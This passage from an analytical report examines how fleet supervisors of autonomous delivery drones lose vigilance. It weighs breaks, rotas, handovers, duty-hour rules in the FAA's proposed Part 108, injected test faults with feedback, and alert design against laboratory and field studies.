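In one experiment, 84 people in four groups watched a long series of lines for an occasional shorter one. The first group did nothing else. The second memorised some digits beforehand; digits then appeared twice during the watch, and people had to respond to any they had memorised. The third also memorised digits but had to recall them only at the end. The fourth saw digits during the watch but ignored them. Detection held steady only in the second group, which had to use its memory of the digits during the watch.

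If the result holds, two interruptions of a few seconds each can prevent a decline during a watch of well over half an hour. But each group had only about 21 people, and a decline is easy to miss in a group that small.

Helton and Russell (2012) tried similar interruptions in *Brief Mental Breaks and Content-Free Cues May Not Keep You Focused* and still found a decline. They later compared rest with switching tasks, partly with Ross. In *Rest Is Best* (2015), people who rested during an interruption did better afterwards than people who switched to another task. If a faded goal were the only cause of the decline, any change of activity should have worked as well as rest. The advantage of rest fits the theory of depleted resources better, because a second task keeps using attention that rest would save.

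Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupting Monotony While Increasing Demand*, found benefits from an intervening task as well as from rest. Simple depletion does not readily explain why extra work would help. Rest is the safer choice on this evidence, but a change of task sometimes helps too, probably depending on how much the new task differs from monitoring.

Rotating supervisors between two fleets hardly changes their task. The second workstation has the same map, the same kind of status list and the same empty alert panel. A supervisor exhausted by comparing battery levels from memory would have to make more of the same comparisons, and a bored one would find the second fleet just as dull. The theory of mindless routine offers the best case for the move, since unfamiliar aircraft might make a supervisor read the list properly for a few minutes. Inspecting aircraft or calling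 a customer would be a greater change, and a walk outside would be greater still.

### What a handover loses

A supervisor who takes over 20 aircraft can see the present state of each one but lacks the previous supervisor's memory of them. Unless the display keeps a history, the new supervisor cannot compare aircraft 12's battery with its readings from that morning, so a gradual drain has to grow larger before it is noticeable. The previous supervisor may also not mention a vague suspicion about aircraft 12, because people tend to pass on the problems they are sure of.

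Delivery flights are short, which limits some of the harm from handovers. The longest round trips at Wing take about 12 minutes in cruise, so with a handover every 30 minutes, roughly two in five of those flights change supervisors in the air. Twelve minutes after taking over, the new supervisor has seen every aircraft in flight take off, but still does not know how each one has behaved over the day.

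Kidd and Kinkade found that controllers performed markedly worse in their first five minutes, which is the best available clue to how long an incoming supervisor's disadvantage lasts. The outgoing supervisor could stay for five minutes to explain the situation, but that would shorten someone's rest. A company can at least forbid handovers while an alert is open.

Handovers also have an advantage, because the incoming supervisor may question warnings that the previous one had learned to dismiss. For example, they may ask why nobody has grounded an aircraft with repeated radio-link warnings.

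### Three supervisors for two positions

Suppose a company has two workstations, each with 20 aircraft, and must staff both for eight hours. With two supervisors, each must watch for the full eight hours without a break. With a third supervisor, two can watch while one rests, so each watches for an average of 5 hours 20 minutes, or two-thirds of the shift.

The supervisors change places one at a time, 15 minutes apart, so that no watch lasts longer than 30 minutes. One of them watches fleet A from 9:00 to 9:30, rests for 15 minutes, and then watches fleet B from 9:45 to 10:15. After another rest, she returns to fleet A at 10:30, an hour after leaving it. One of the two fleets gets a new supervisor every 15 minutes, so there are 31 handovers during the shift, not counting those at its start and end.

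If a planner had everyone change on the half hour, the same three people would each spend 30 minutes on fleet A, 30 on fleet B and 30 resting. That rota also has 30-minute watches on paper, but each supervisor would look at a status list for an hour without a break.

| Rota | Supervisors | Longest time at a screen | Rest afterwards | Handovers | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken watch each | 2 | 8 hours | None | 0 | 16 |
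| 60 minutes on one fleet, then rest | 3 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 | 24 |
| 30 minutes on each fleet in turn, then rest | 3 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 | 24 |
| 30 minutes on one fleet, then rest | 3 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 31 | 24 |
| 30 minutes on, 30 off, as in Mackworth's trial | 4 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 | 32 |

Nobody watches for eight hours without a meal break, so the first row understates both the number of handovers and the staff needed. Moving people between fleets before they rest doubles the handovers from 15 to 30 and adds no rest. This makes sense only if switching to a second fleet refreshes people, and there is little reason to think it does.

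The benefit of 30-minute watches depends on how steeply supervisors' performance declines. Suppose supervisors miss 15% of unalerted anomalies in the first half hour and 25% in each later half hour, roughly the drop in the clock test, and recover completely after 15 minutes of rest. They would miss an average of 24.4% over an unbroken shift and 15% with 30-minute watches, a reduction of 9.4 percentage points.

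Handovers reduce that gain. The first five minutes are a sixth of each watch, so the rota loses its whole advantage if supervisors who have just taken over miss an extra 56 percentage points of anomalies during those minutes. They might miss that many warnings that last only 20 seconds, but they are unlikely to miss that many slow problems, such as a battery draining over half an hour, because they can still notice those after the first five minutes.

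The gain is small in absolute terms because the anomalies are rare. At the earlier rate of one unalerted anomaly per fleet every 125 shifts, two fleets together have one about every 62 shifts. With the rota, supervisors would therefore catch one more anomaly about every 670 shifts, and each shift would require eight extra paid hours. That is about 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half years of one person's work, for each extra detection. This much work might be reasonable to prevent an aircraft from crashing onto a street, but not to prevent a late parcel delivery.

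Even this estimate assumes that supervisors decline as people do in the clock test. If they miss as many anomalies in the first hour as in the eighth, as people watching many sources did in Adams's experiments, breaks have no decline to reverse and the handovers only do harm. The company would do better to divide the 40 aircraft among three supervisors who all keep watching. Each would have 13 or 14 aircraft and could look at every line about once every 80 seconds instead of every two minutes, with no handovers. A company should check whether its supervisors miss more anomalies as the shift goes on before it spends money on either arrangement.

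### The 20-minute limit for baggage screeners

European law already limits continuous watching for people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2015/1998 on aviation security, they should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes continuously. They must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes. The limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

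With a steady queue, the limit requires three screeners for every two machines, the same ratio as in the example. Screeners may search bags or direct passengers during the ten minutes instead of resting. These tasks differ from reading X-ray images far more than watching one fleet's status list differs from watching another's.

Field studies disagree about whether screeners' detection falls during a session, so the 20-minute limit has not been shown to be the best one even for screeners. It would also be hard to apply to fleet supervisors. A status list has no queue, and the supervisor decides when to look at each line, so a company could argue that there is never an uninterrupted flow and the limit does not apply. A workable rule would have to limit time at the display.

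### The flight coordinator in the US proposal

US regulators have taken a different approach. On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) published its proposed Part 108, which would replace many case-by-case waivers with general rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Congress gave the agency 16 months from that date, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. AVweb reported that the final text was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules, where it had been since 10 July. The roles and limits below therefore come from the proposal, and the final rule may change them. In January 2026, the agency issued a notice also titled *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, which reopened public comment on right of way and on how aircraft make themselves electronically visible, but not on staffing.

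The proposal splits responsibility between two jobs with confusing titles. The supervisor at the workstation is the "flight coordinator", who, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, directly oversees the aircraft and intervenes when necessary. The "operations supervisor" is a manager, who answers for the safety and security of the whole operation and for staff training. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The NAAA, a trade association for agricultural aviation, notes that small operators with a permit and larger ones with a certificate would all have to fill both positions.

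Pilot Institute, a training company, quotes the FAA as saying it would drop the certificate because, as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease." Flight coordinators would instead need five hours' experience with the particular make and model, supervised by a qualified person, and five hours in every 12 months to stay current. Five hours is enough to learn a display but not to encounter the events that matter. If unalerted anomalies occur once per 1,000 hours on watch, the chance of seeing one in five hours is about 0.5%.

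DroneUp, a drone company, opposes the change. It argues that "flight coordinator" is an ambiguous title without the rigour of established safety jobs, and wants to keep the remote pilot. Failing that, it asks the FAA to train coordinators to the standard of §135.619, which covers people who monitor air ambulance helicopters from the ground. The section also requires these specialists to start work early enough to learn the weather, the flights in progress and the condition of the helicopters before they take over, and normally limits them to ten consecutive hours of duty.

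The proposal sets no fixed number of aircraft per coordinator. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a lawyer's guide to the text, explains that §108.210(b) would bar a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Pilot Institute adds that manufacturers would have to state the ratio of aircraft to coordinators in their manuals, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. A delivery company with a permit could operate up to 100 aircraft. That limit applies to the company's fleet, and a certificate could lift it.

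A ratio of this kind does not vary with time on duty. A coordinator who can safely manage 50 aircraft in the first half hour may not be able to in the tenth hour, and an emergency drill at the start of a shift would not reveal the difference. To account for vigilance when setting a ratio, a manufacturer would have to test coordinators late in long shifts, using faults that trigger no alert.

The FAA would require operators to record each flight's date, time and duration and the staff assigned to it. A company could use these records to work out how long each coordinator had been on watch when something went wrong. It would also have to log the time of each handover, or a flight that changed coordinators in the air would appear under the wrong person's name or under two names with no record of when one took over from the other.

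### Limits on hours

Pilot Institute gives the duty limits in §108.330 of the proposal as follows:

| Period | Limit |
|---|---|
| Day | At most 14 hours of work |
| Any 24 hours | At least 10 continuous hours of rest |
| Week | At most 50 hours of work, with at least one day off |

None of these figures limits how long a coordinator may watch without a break. Wing's sites launch flights between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., so one person working the daily maximum could cover all but an hour of the day's departures. The weekly limit would allow three such days plus an eight-hour day.

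European rules for drone crews leave more to the company. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2019/947, remote pilots must not work when fatigue makes them unfit. European authorities approve riskier flights through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. For operations that need more than basic safeguards, this procedure requires the company to define suitable duty and rest times for its remote crew. At the most demanding level, the company also needs a system for managing fatigue. The company could include a limit on continuous watching, but the procedure does not set one.

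Limits on daily and weekly hours mainly prevent sleep loss. Ten hours away from work give a person time to travel home, eat and sleep, and a day off allows some recovery after several nights of too little sleep. The slower reactions after night shifts at Nellis suggest that this protection matters.

The limits only partly protect sleep. Suppose a coordinator wakes at 7 a.m. and works from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. The 14-hour shift follows ten hours off, so it meets the daily limits, yet the coordinator may have been awake for 25 hours by the end. Stricter limits for night work would address this problem.

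Limits on duty time would not address the decline in vigilance seen in laboratory studies, which occurs within an hour even in people who have slept well. If vigilance fell as quickly as Teichner found, a well-rested coordinator would still spend more than 13 hours of a 14-hour shift at the reduced level.

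## Trials of artificial signals and feedback

Anomalies remain rare even when supervisors work shorter watches and rest more. To give supervisors more anomalies to detect, a company can show them artificial faults.

The software inserts a false battery drain on aircraft 12 at a random moment, then records whether the supervisor reports it and how long that takes. After a report, or after three minutes without one, the software restores the true reading, identifies the drain as a test, and shows feedback such as "detected after 70 seconds" or "missed". It also logs any false alarms between tests.

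Several parts of this procedure might improve detection. The tests make critical events more common, which should loosen the supervisor's criterion. They also give practice at recognising faults, and people may try harder when someone is scoring their performance. Psychologists call the feedback "knowledge of results". Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, define it as information about the speed or accuracy of a person's responses, and note that researchers still don't know why it helps. It could teach people what a signal looks like, or simply motivate them.

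A company has practical reasons to care which part works. For instance, if supervisors only need to see more anomalies, the company doesn't have to keep individual scores, which some supervisors would resent.

### Early experiments

In 1960, Baker suggested using artificial signals to maintain vigilance, and Wilkinson published a more elaborate trial in 1964. *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes Wilkinson's method. People listened for an hour a day over five days, trying to tell 0.5-second tones from 0.37-second tones against background noise. On two of the days, some of them heard 40 extra signals identical to the real ones, with full, partial or no knowledge of results.

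Wilkinson's artificial signals improved detection of the real ones, and knowledge of results improved it further. False alarms also rose, so at least part of the gain came from a looser criterion. This is expected, because a listener without feedback cannot tell an identical artificial signal from a real one, so adding artificial signals simply raises the signal probability for that listener.

Reece reasoned that if the criterion rises during a watch, increasingly frequent artificial signals should hold it down. In a visual task, she kept the probability of real signals constant and made artificial ones more frequent as the session went on. The criterion stayed steady and the decline in detection disappeared. Making the real signals more frequent had the same effect. A company could copy this by scheduling more tests late in a shift than early.

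The number of artificial signals seems to matter, though the early results give no clear optimum. According to Reece, Budin (1965) found that a few artificial signals kept performance stable while many made the decline worse. Baker and O'Hanlon (1968) had people look for changes in brightness for 90 minutes, and a second display beside the main one could show examples. Some people saw examples once every half hour and others could call them up, but neither group detected significantly more signals on average than people who saw none.

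Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection and performance feedback*, point out that sonar targets are very rare and that operators usually get no feedback on their performance. Fleet supervisors share both difficulties, and the four experiments in the paper concerned a remedy for both. However, sonar signals are weak or brief, so an operator can look straight at one and fail to see it. A fleet supervisor can read a battery level easily, but has to look at the right line and realise that the figure is wrong. Sonar is therefore a better model for detecting a faint or momentary sign of trouble than for detecting a slow battery drain.

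### Bursts of practice and scattered tests

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried concentrating the tests in one part of a session. People searched simulated baggage for guns and knives, which were rare. In the middle of the session, they saw a short run of images, half of which contained a weapon. After each answer in this run, the display circled any weapon in red and showed whether the answer was right. The feedback stopped when the run ended.

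Caruso and colleagues explain that searchers judged how common weapons were from the only images with feedback, and kept using a looser criterion for reporting a weapon in the images that followed. They report the same carry-over in a later trial with newly trained airport screeners. Misses fell as a result, but needless bag searches probably increased.

Becker and colleagues compared a burst of this kind with tests scattered through the session. They had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images, and students got no feedback on these. In one part of the session, the researchers added 50 tests with feedback, either in a burst halfway through or scattered at random. Both arrangements raised hits on the ordinary images by a similar amount, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

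Becker and colleagues infer that the tests made people better at finding targets rather than readier to report them, but false alarms were too rare to establish this. In another of their experiments, hits rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If the false-alarm rate began at 1%, a change in the criterion for reporting targets large enough to explain that rise would increase the false-alarm rate only to about 1.5%. That is less than one extra false alarm per person over the 120 images without a target, which the experiment could easily have missed.

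Eye tracking gives better support for their view. With tests, people failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the images that contained one, compared with 17.8% without tests. They were about as likely in both conditions to look straight at a target and not recognise it. The tests mainly changed where people looked, which is encouraging for a supervisor who has to choose which of 160 readings to look at.

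### Feedback without tests, and tests without feedback

Becker and colleagues also gave one group tests with feedback and another group tests that looked like any other image. Hits rose in both groups, so feedback is not essential. The group with feedback detected 75% of targets overall and the other group 68%, which is partly why they recommend feedback. But these averages include a part of the session in which neither group had tests or feedback, and the gap in that part did not differ significantly from the gap in the part with tests, so the groups may have differed from the start.

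Feedback has one clear use, which is to tell people what they missed. Without it, people missed about 30% of the test targets and never learned they had been there. A supervisor who is not told about a missed false drain has no reason to think that drains are common.

The effect of scoring supervisors is harder to isolate. Becker and colleagues mention a study by Miyazaki in which filming people as they searched improved overall detection but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Scoring supervisors might likewise make them more careful in general but leave them poor at finding rare faults.

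*Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites several studies in which people's improved performance continued after the feedback stopped. If the same is true of fleet supervisors, a company could run most of its tests during training and fewer during live shifts. It would still have to find out how long the benefit lasts, since supervisors may work for years after training.

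False feedback can loosen the criterion without artificial signals. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues told searchers that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses, and the searchers then detected more targets. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a mammogram task, people's criterion became too loose. A fleet company would be unwise to copy either method, because a supervisor who discovered the lie would have reason to doubt later messages, including the one that identifies an anomaly as a test.

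### Threat image projection

The largest operational use of artificial signals is in airports. Becker and colleagues explain that many countries require threat image projection, in which software blends a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately displays a message that the threat was fictitious. Managers use the results to monitor each screener, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

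According to research that Becker and colleagues cite, detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. This evidence is encouraging but weak because the airports that adopted the system may also have had newer machines or better training. The US government treats the performance data as security-sensitive, so outside researchers can't check how detection varies with the number or kind of projected images. Meuter and Lacherez's field results also show that projection has not eliminated the vigilance decrement.

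The records also cannot show whether the gains extend to real threats. Airports seldom learn when a screener misses a real weapon, so they have no miss rate for real weapons to compare. Screeners might instead be learning what projected images look like. According to *What Improves People's Ability to Detect Rare Targets*, a guide from the British security research centre CREST, it may not yet be possible to make the images realistic enough to change people's beliefs about how common threats are. Sending someone through the checkpoint with a harmless replica would be a stronger test because the replica produces a genuine X-ray image.

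CREST adds that short, more widely spaced bursts of projected images work just as well. For a fleet, this would leave long periods when any anomaly on the display is real.

A company could also hire a second supervisor for every fleet, though this would cost far more than software that inserts test cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* examined this choice for mammograms, in a country where about 115 people in 100,000 develop breast cancer. Inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case. Because the comparison was with double reading rather than a single unaided reader, this result does not show that test cases are useless.

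### Four tests an hour

Suppose the supervisor of 20 aircraft receives four tests an hour, or 32 in an eight-hour shift. At the earlier rate of 0.16 real anomalies a shift, the share of anomalies that are real is

0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 32) ≈ 1 in 200

The share is much lower for unalerted anomalies, which these tests imitate. In 125 shifts, the supervisor sees 4,000 tests, and one real anomaly of this kind occurs.

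The table shows how the tests change the supervisor's task. The last two rows use the formula for the best criterion, assuming that d′ is 3 and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm.

| Unalerted anomalies, real or artificial | No tests | Four tests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 125 shifts | 15 minutes |
| Share of 4,800 inspections that are the first to show one | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 150 |
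| Hits with the best criterion | 0.2% | 43% |
| False alarms per shift | Almost none | 3 or 4 |

Hits increase greatly, but so do false alarms. At 43%, the supervisor would catch one real unalerted anomaly about every 290 shifts and raise about 1,060 false alarms over the same period. The formula still treats each glance as a separate decision, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the figures.

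The signal probability in Mackworth's clock test was also one in 150, and people's detection still declined over time. So four tests an hour might raise detection at the start of a shift without preventing a later decline.

The rate of artificial signals may also be too low. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research, reproduces the abstract of an experiment with six-hour watches. Detection held steady at 40, 20 and 10 signals an hour but fell markedly at seven and at four. The subjects, who may not have been human, risked an electric shock for missing a signal. At ten signals an hour, their performance also declined when the researchers changed the likelihood of a shock. A fleet supervisor faces no comparable penalty for missing an artificial signal, so even ten an hour might not be enough.

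The tests would make detection far easier to measure, whether or not they improved it. One supervisor tested over 21 shifts would provide the 82 events needed from the first hour and the 82 needed from the last, whereas collecting as many real anomalies would take 50 supervisors more than six years. The company would be measuring detection of tests rather than of real anomalies, but it could find out whether that detection declined over a shift before paying for extra staff to provide breaks.

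### Tests among live aircraft

When a baggage screener reports a projected image of a gun, the worst result is usually a short delay on the conveyor belt. A fleet supervisor, by contrast, has controls that affect aircraft still flying during the test.

A supervisor who has seen 199 tests for every real anomaly may reasonably assume that the next anomaly is also a test. The supervisor might then wait three minutes to see whether the software restores the reading, so the tests would improve detection but slow the response. The best safeguard is to reveal each test as soon as the supervisor reports it. Reporting then becomes the quickest way to find out whether an anomaly is real, because a message appears only if it was a test.

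Telling supervisors that an anomaly was a test can cause a different mistake when the test overlaps with a real fault. A supervisor who reports an odd battery reading and learns that aircraft 12's reading was a test may dismiss a real drain on aircraft 9 as part of the same exercise. If three-minute tests begin at random times, four an hour on average, a real drain that lasts ten minutes will overlap with at least one test about 58% of the time. The message should therefore name the aircraft and the reading, and the software should cancel any test as soon as it detects a real fault, though it can't do this for unalerted anomalies, which it has not detected.

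A test may also lead the supervisor to act on an aircraft that has no fault. Someone who detects 80% of the tests and recalls the aircraft each time would turn back about 26 deliveries a shift. Software could block the recall during a test, but the supervisor might need to recall the aircraft for another reason, such as an approaching helicopter. A separate "report" button is safer. The supervisor presses it, learns within a second whether the anomaly is a test, and keeps full control of the aircraft.

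Even then, a false battery reading hides the true one. Replacing the figure for three minutes would arguably breach Wing's waiver, which requires real-time readings. A company could avoid the problem by adding a simulated aircraft to the list instead of changing a real one's readings. Aircraft come and go all day, so one more might not stand out. The simulated aircraft would need a plausible delivery order and route, and the software that keeps real aircraft apart would have to ignore it.

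Another safeguard is a shadow display, a copy of the workstation that shows recorded or simulated flights and has no link to any aircraft. It removes the risk of a mistaken command, but the supervisor knows that nothing on it is real. It suits bursts of practice like those in Wolfe's experiment, perhaps just before a supervisor takes over a fleet. Practising during a watch would distract the supervisor from the live aircraft unless a colleague covered for them.

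None of the trials of artificial signals described here involved people supervising autonomous aircraft. *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (2014), a Canadian military study, did concern drone operators, but it used vibrations against the skin. Like the MIT group's chimes, the vibrations gave operators no event to find, so the study does not show how operators would respond to false anomalies.

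### Tests for faults that nobody has foreseen

In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for two rare letters, T and O, and the researchers varied how many of the tests showed each letter. The table gives the resulting change in hits on ordinary images, in standard deviations.

| Share of tests that showed the letter | Change in hits |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not significant) |
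| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the tests. A supervisor who sees 32 false battery drains every shift might therefore become very good at spotting battery drains without becoming any better at noticing an aircraft that flies slightly too slowly.

Feedback from one kind of monitoring may not help with another. Becker, Warm and Dember (1994) found that practice with feedback on comparing things side by side did not help people who later had to compare them with a remembered standard. Practice from memory did help with side-by-side comparison, but much less than practice on the same kind of task. These results contradict Wiener's 1967 argument, described by Szalma (1997), that practice on one vigilance task should help with any other. A company should therefore include tests that the supervisor can detect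 only by remembering earlier readings, such as a battery that is normal for the fleet but unusual for that aircraft.

Tests probably don't have to match real faults exactly. In Wolfe and colleagues' baggage experiment, the practice images showed different guns and knives from those in the rest of the session, and detection still improved. Becker and colleagues think varied examples from one category, such as weapons, might help people find other items in that category, though nobody has yet shown this for tests of this kind.

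For a fleet, the useful categories of test may be the ways readings can go wrong rather than particular faults. One test might show a value drifting slowly from its usual level. Another might show two inconsistent readings, such as a steady ground speed on an aircraft whose position has stopped changing. A supervisor who learns to look for drift and inconsistency would have some chance of noticing a fault that no engineer has listed.

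Designers can still accidentally reveal that a fault is a test. If every false battery drain starts abruptly and lasts exactly three minutes, supervisors will learn to recognise simulated drains instead of real ones. Copying readings from recorded faults would help, as long as all the related readings change together. The most convincing test would fly a real aircraft with a deliberately weakened battery over closed ground, with enough charge to land safely. The readings would then be true, and recalling the aircraft would be the right response.

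A company can check whether its tests help supervisors detect unfamiliar faults by leaving some kinds of fault out of the regular tests. Suppose each of 50 supervisors sees a new kind of fault once, after months of tests on other kinds. If 30 of them detect it, the estimated detection rate for unfamiliar faults is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Comparing that with the rate among supervisors who have had no tests would show whether the practice had helped. The company can use each kind of fault only once for this check, because supervisors are familiar with it after the feedback.

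Tests on the present displays cannot include hazards that the displays do not show, such as the crane or the marquee. A designer could add a simulated marquee only if the workstation showed a current picture of the ground.

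## Trials of alerts, display design and operator-state monitoring

A company can use breaks, rotation and artificial faults to try to make supervisors better at watching. It could instead relieve them of watching by having software check every reading and call them when one looks wrong. Between calls, they could plan maintenance or answer customers.

Hancock's criticism of monitoring jobs and the air traffic experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues both support this idea. In the experiment, detection held steady when a reliable voice announced every collision course. Software applies the same check to every reading throughout a shift, so time on watch should not affect whether an alert sounds.

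Supervisors at Wing and Zipline already depend on alerts for most faults, so they would mainly give up reading the status list in quiet periods. They would then no longer notice anomalies the software misses. In the earlier example, one of these occurs every 125 shifts. If a supervisor who reads the list detects 40% of them, one who stops reading it would miss one more anomaly about every 310 shifts. A company might accept that in exchange for hours of other work every day, depending on how much harm an undetected anomaly can do.

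Supervisors would also need time to understand the situation after each call. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes the fan-out model, which predicts how many robots one person can manage by comparing how long a robot can go without attention with how long the person then needs to deal with it. If a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can manage ten. When Cummings and colleagues added the time that robots spend waiting, including the time the person needs to catch up with events, the predicted number fell by between 36% and 67%, which would reduce ten robots to between three and six.

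The formula gives absurd answers for a reliable fleet. If each aircraft has one anomaly per 1,000 hours and each anomaly takes ten minutes of attention, the formula allows one supervisor to oversee about 6,000 aircraft. It assumes that the supervisor learns of every problem, so it cannot set a safe limit on fleet size when anomalies occur without an alert.

### False alerts in a growing fleet

Suppose the software checks eight readings on each aircraft every ten minutes, or 48 times a shift, and wrongly flags one normal reading in 1,000. The error rate is invented. With 20 aircraft,

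false alerts per shift = 20 aircraft × 8 readings × 48 checks × 0.001 = 7.7

The table compares these with real anomalies, assuming one per 1,000 flight hours and software that flags 95% of them.

| Aircraft | False alerts per shift | Average gap between them | Real anomalies flagged per shift | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7 | 62 minutes | 0.15 | 1 in 52 |
| 50 | 19 | 25 minutes | 0.38 | 1 in 52 |
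| 100 | 38 | 12.5 minutes | 0.76 | 1 in 52 |

A larger fleet produces more false alerts but also more real anomalies, so the share of alerts that are real stays the same. If each false alert takes two minutes to check, a supervisor of 100 aircraft spends 77 minutes of the shift on them. The chance that another false alert arrives during any one check is 15%. This assumes that alerts are independent, but a storm or radio interference could trigger a dozen at once.

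A designer can reduce false alerts by raising the software's criterion, so that it flags a reading only on stronger evidence. If its sensitivity stays the same and it wrongly flags one normal reading in 10,000, the supervisor of 100 aircraft gets about four false alerts a shift instead of 38. But under the bell-curve model used earlier, the software then flags about 85% of anomalies instead of 95%. For a supervisor of 20 aircraft, it would miss an anomaly about every 40 shifts instead of every 125. The designer can avoid this trade-off only by improving the software's sensitivity, for example with better sensors or a longer history of each battery.

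### Responses to unreliable alerts

A supervisor who has checked 51 false alerts for every real one has good reason to delay checking the next. Some evidence suggests that people respond less to unreliable systems. In Hitchcock and colleagues' experiment, detection declined more when the cues were less reliable. Bahodi and colleagues cite a study by Moralez and colleagues in which 81.3% of people were willing to help a robot if they had not seen it fail, but only 59.4% helped after watching it make two major errors. In another study they cite, drivers had less confidence in a skid warning that often came too early.

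These studies make it plausible that supervisors respond more slowly to unreliable alerts, but none of them measured response times after dozens of false alerts in a single shift.

People can also miss an alert entirely. The review of air traffic studies by Aich and colleagues includes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which a model based on the eye movements of 26 people predicted failures to notice warnings. Its precision was 80%, so about one in five of the failures it predicted did not happen.

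More reliable alerts may speed up responses to the faults the software detects but make supervisors less likely to notice faults it misses. A supervisor who expects false alerts has to check the readings before acting, which delays the response to a real fault but keeps the supervisor familiar with the display. After a year in which every alert was real and nothing else seemed to go wrong, a supervisor has little reason to read the status list.

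Alerts could help more by showing how urgent a problem is. A participant in Bahodi and colleagues' study wanted to see how likely a robot was to recover by itself. For aircraft 7's weak radio link, the alert might show that 95% of such faults clear within a minute. The supervisor could then wait a minute without ignoring the alert.

### Warnings and the rest of the display

Bahodi and colleagues tested how warnings change the way people monitor several robots. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, and excluded one from the analysis who preferred to watch the robots without intervening. Each person supervised three or six simulated robots that followed planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to veer off its path at 15 degrees. If the person didn't steer it back within six seconds, it either returned to its path by itself or stopped.

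A list beside the map showed each robot's status. In half the tasks, an orange warning appeared in the list when a robot left its path. In the others, people had to notice the deviation on the map.

With six robots, people reacted to a deviation about two seconds sooner when they had warnings, and the median number of robots that stopped was zero, compared with two without warnings. With three robots, people reacted about one second sooner when they had warnings.

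The warnings also seem to have changed where people looked. In interviews, more than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back rather than to monitor them. One participant lost track of the other robots while dealing with each warning. Six still preferred to rely on the map. Bahodi and colleagues did not track eye movements, so this evidence depends on participants' memories.

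A fleet supervisor who watches only for warnings could easily miss an aircraft whose position has stopped changing on the map. The experiment cannot show how often that would happen, because the software flagged every deviation. A better test would leave a few deviations out of the warning list and count how many people noticed them on the map. It would also need to last longer, since each task took two and a half minutes and included about 30 deviations.

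Several participants suggested putting the warnings on the map. Bahodi and colleagues also cite an air traffic simulation in which an animated box around an item caught people's attention without making them lose track of their main task. A box around one aircraft on a fleet map would at least draw the supervisor's eyes to the area where other aircraft are flying.

### Chimes in a four-hour mission

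An alert can also prompt people to look at the display when the software has found nothing wrong. In 2012, Mkrtchyan and colleagues used the MIT simulator from Hart's four-hour study to test whether a sound could get other people to return to the display regularly, as Hart's second-best performer had done.

Nine students each supervised four uncrewed vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days. In one session, wireless headphones played a doorbell-like chime, and how often it played varied in a repeating cycle. The other session had no chimes. The researchers varied which session came first.

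The chimes, which were meant to prompt participants to look at the display, had no overall benefit. Performance scores were slightly lower with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chimes also did not change how much participants did or how they divided their attention. Some participants found it confusing when a chime sounded while they were already using the display.

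Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that the chimes helped the most distracted participant, who looked away for 31% of the session with chimes. He was the only one whose attention to the display rose and fell with the number of chimes. However, if the researchers tested all nine people at the usual 5% threshold, they had a 37% probability of getting at least one significant result by chance.

His scores are also weak evidence. He scored above the group average with chimes and below it without them, but his score was lower with chimes than without. The session with chimes was his first, so practice may have raised his score in the second. Comparing him with the group doesn't provide stronger evidence, because the group's average was also lower with chimes.

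The students were distracted for only about 29 minutes in four hours, which left little room for improvement. The trial also had only nine participants, so an effect had to be very large, about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Pay may also have kept the students attentive. Each received $400 for two sessions, about $50 an hour, and the best performer won a $250 gift card. A fleet supervisor does the same work for years and rarely gains anything by watching a quiet display. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether chimes would help bored supervisors. Mkrtchyan and colleagues wanted to repeat it with people who find it hard to stay attentive.

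### Tasks and displays for keeping people engaged

Another approach is to make quiet periods more interesting. In an experiment by Bodala and colleagues (2016), cited by Aich and colleagues, adding challenges to a task improved vigilance, as measured by brain signals and eye tracking. Badea and colleagues (2025) turned automated air traffic control into a game by adding fictional aircraft to a simulation. The review by Aich and colleagues gives no detection rates for either trial.

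A company needs detection rates to tell whether such a game makes its fleet safer. Fictional aircraft might keep a supervisor cheerful and alert but draw attention away from the real ones. Artificial anomalies are less likely to distract supervisors, because they have to be found in the same readings as real faults.

People's mood and performance can also change in different directions. The students in Wohleber and colleagues' study were much less engaged by the end of the session, although their accuracy had recovered. In the chime trial, people generally rated their performance high and felt they had little to do. Neither rating shows how many unexpected faults they would have detected.

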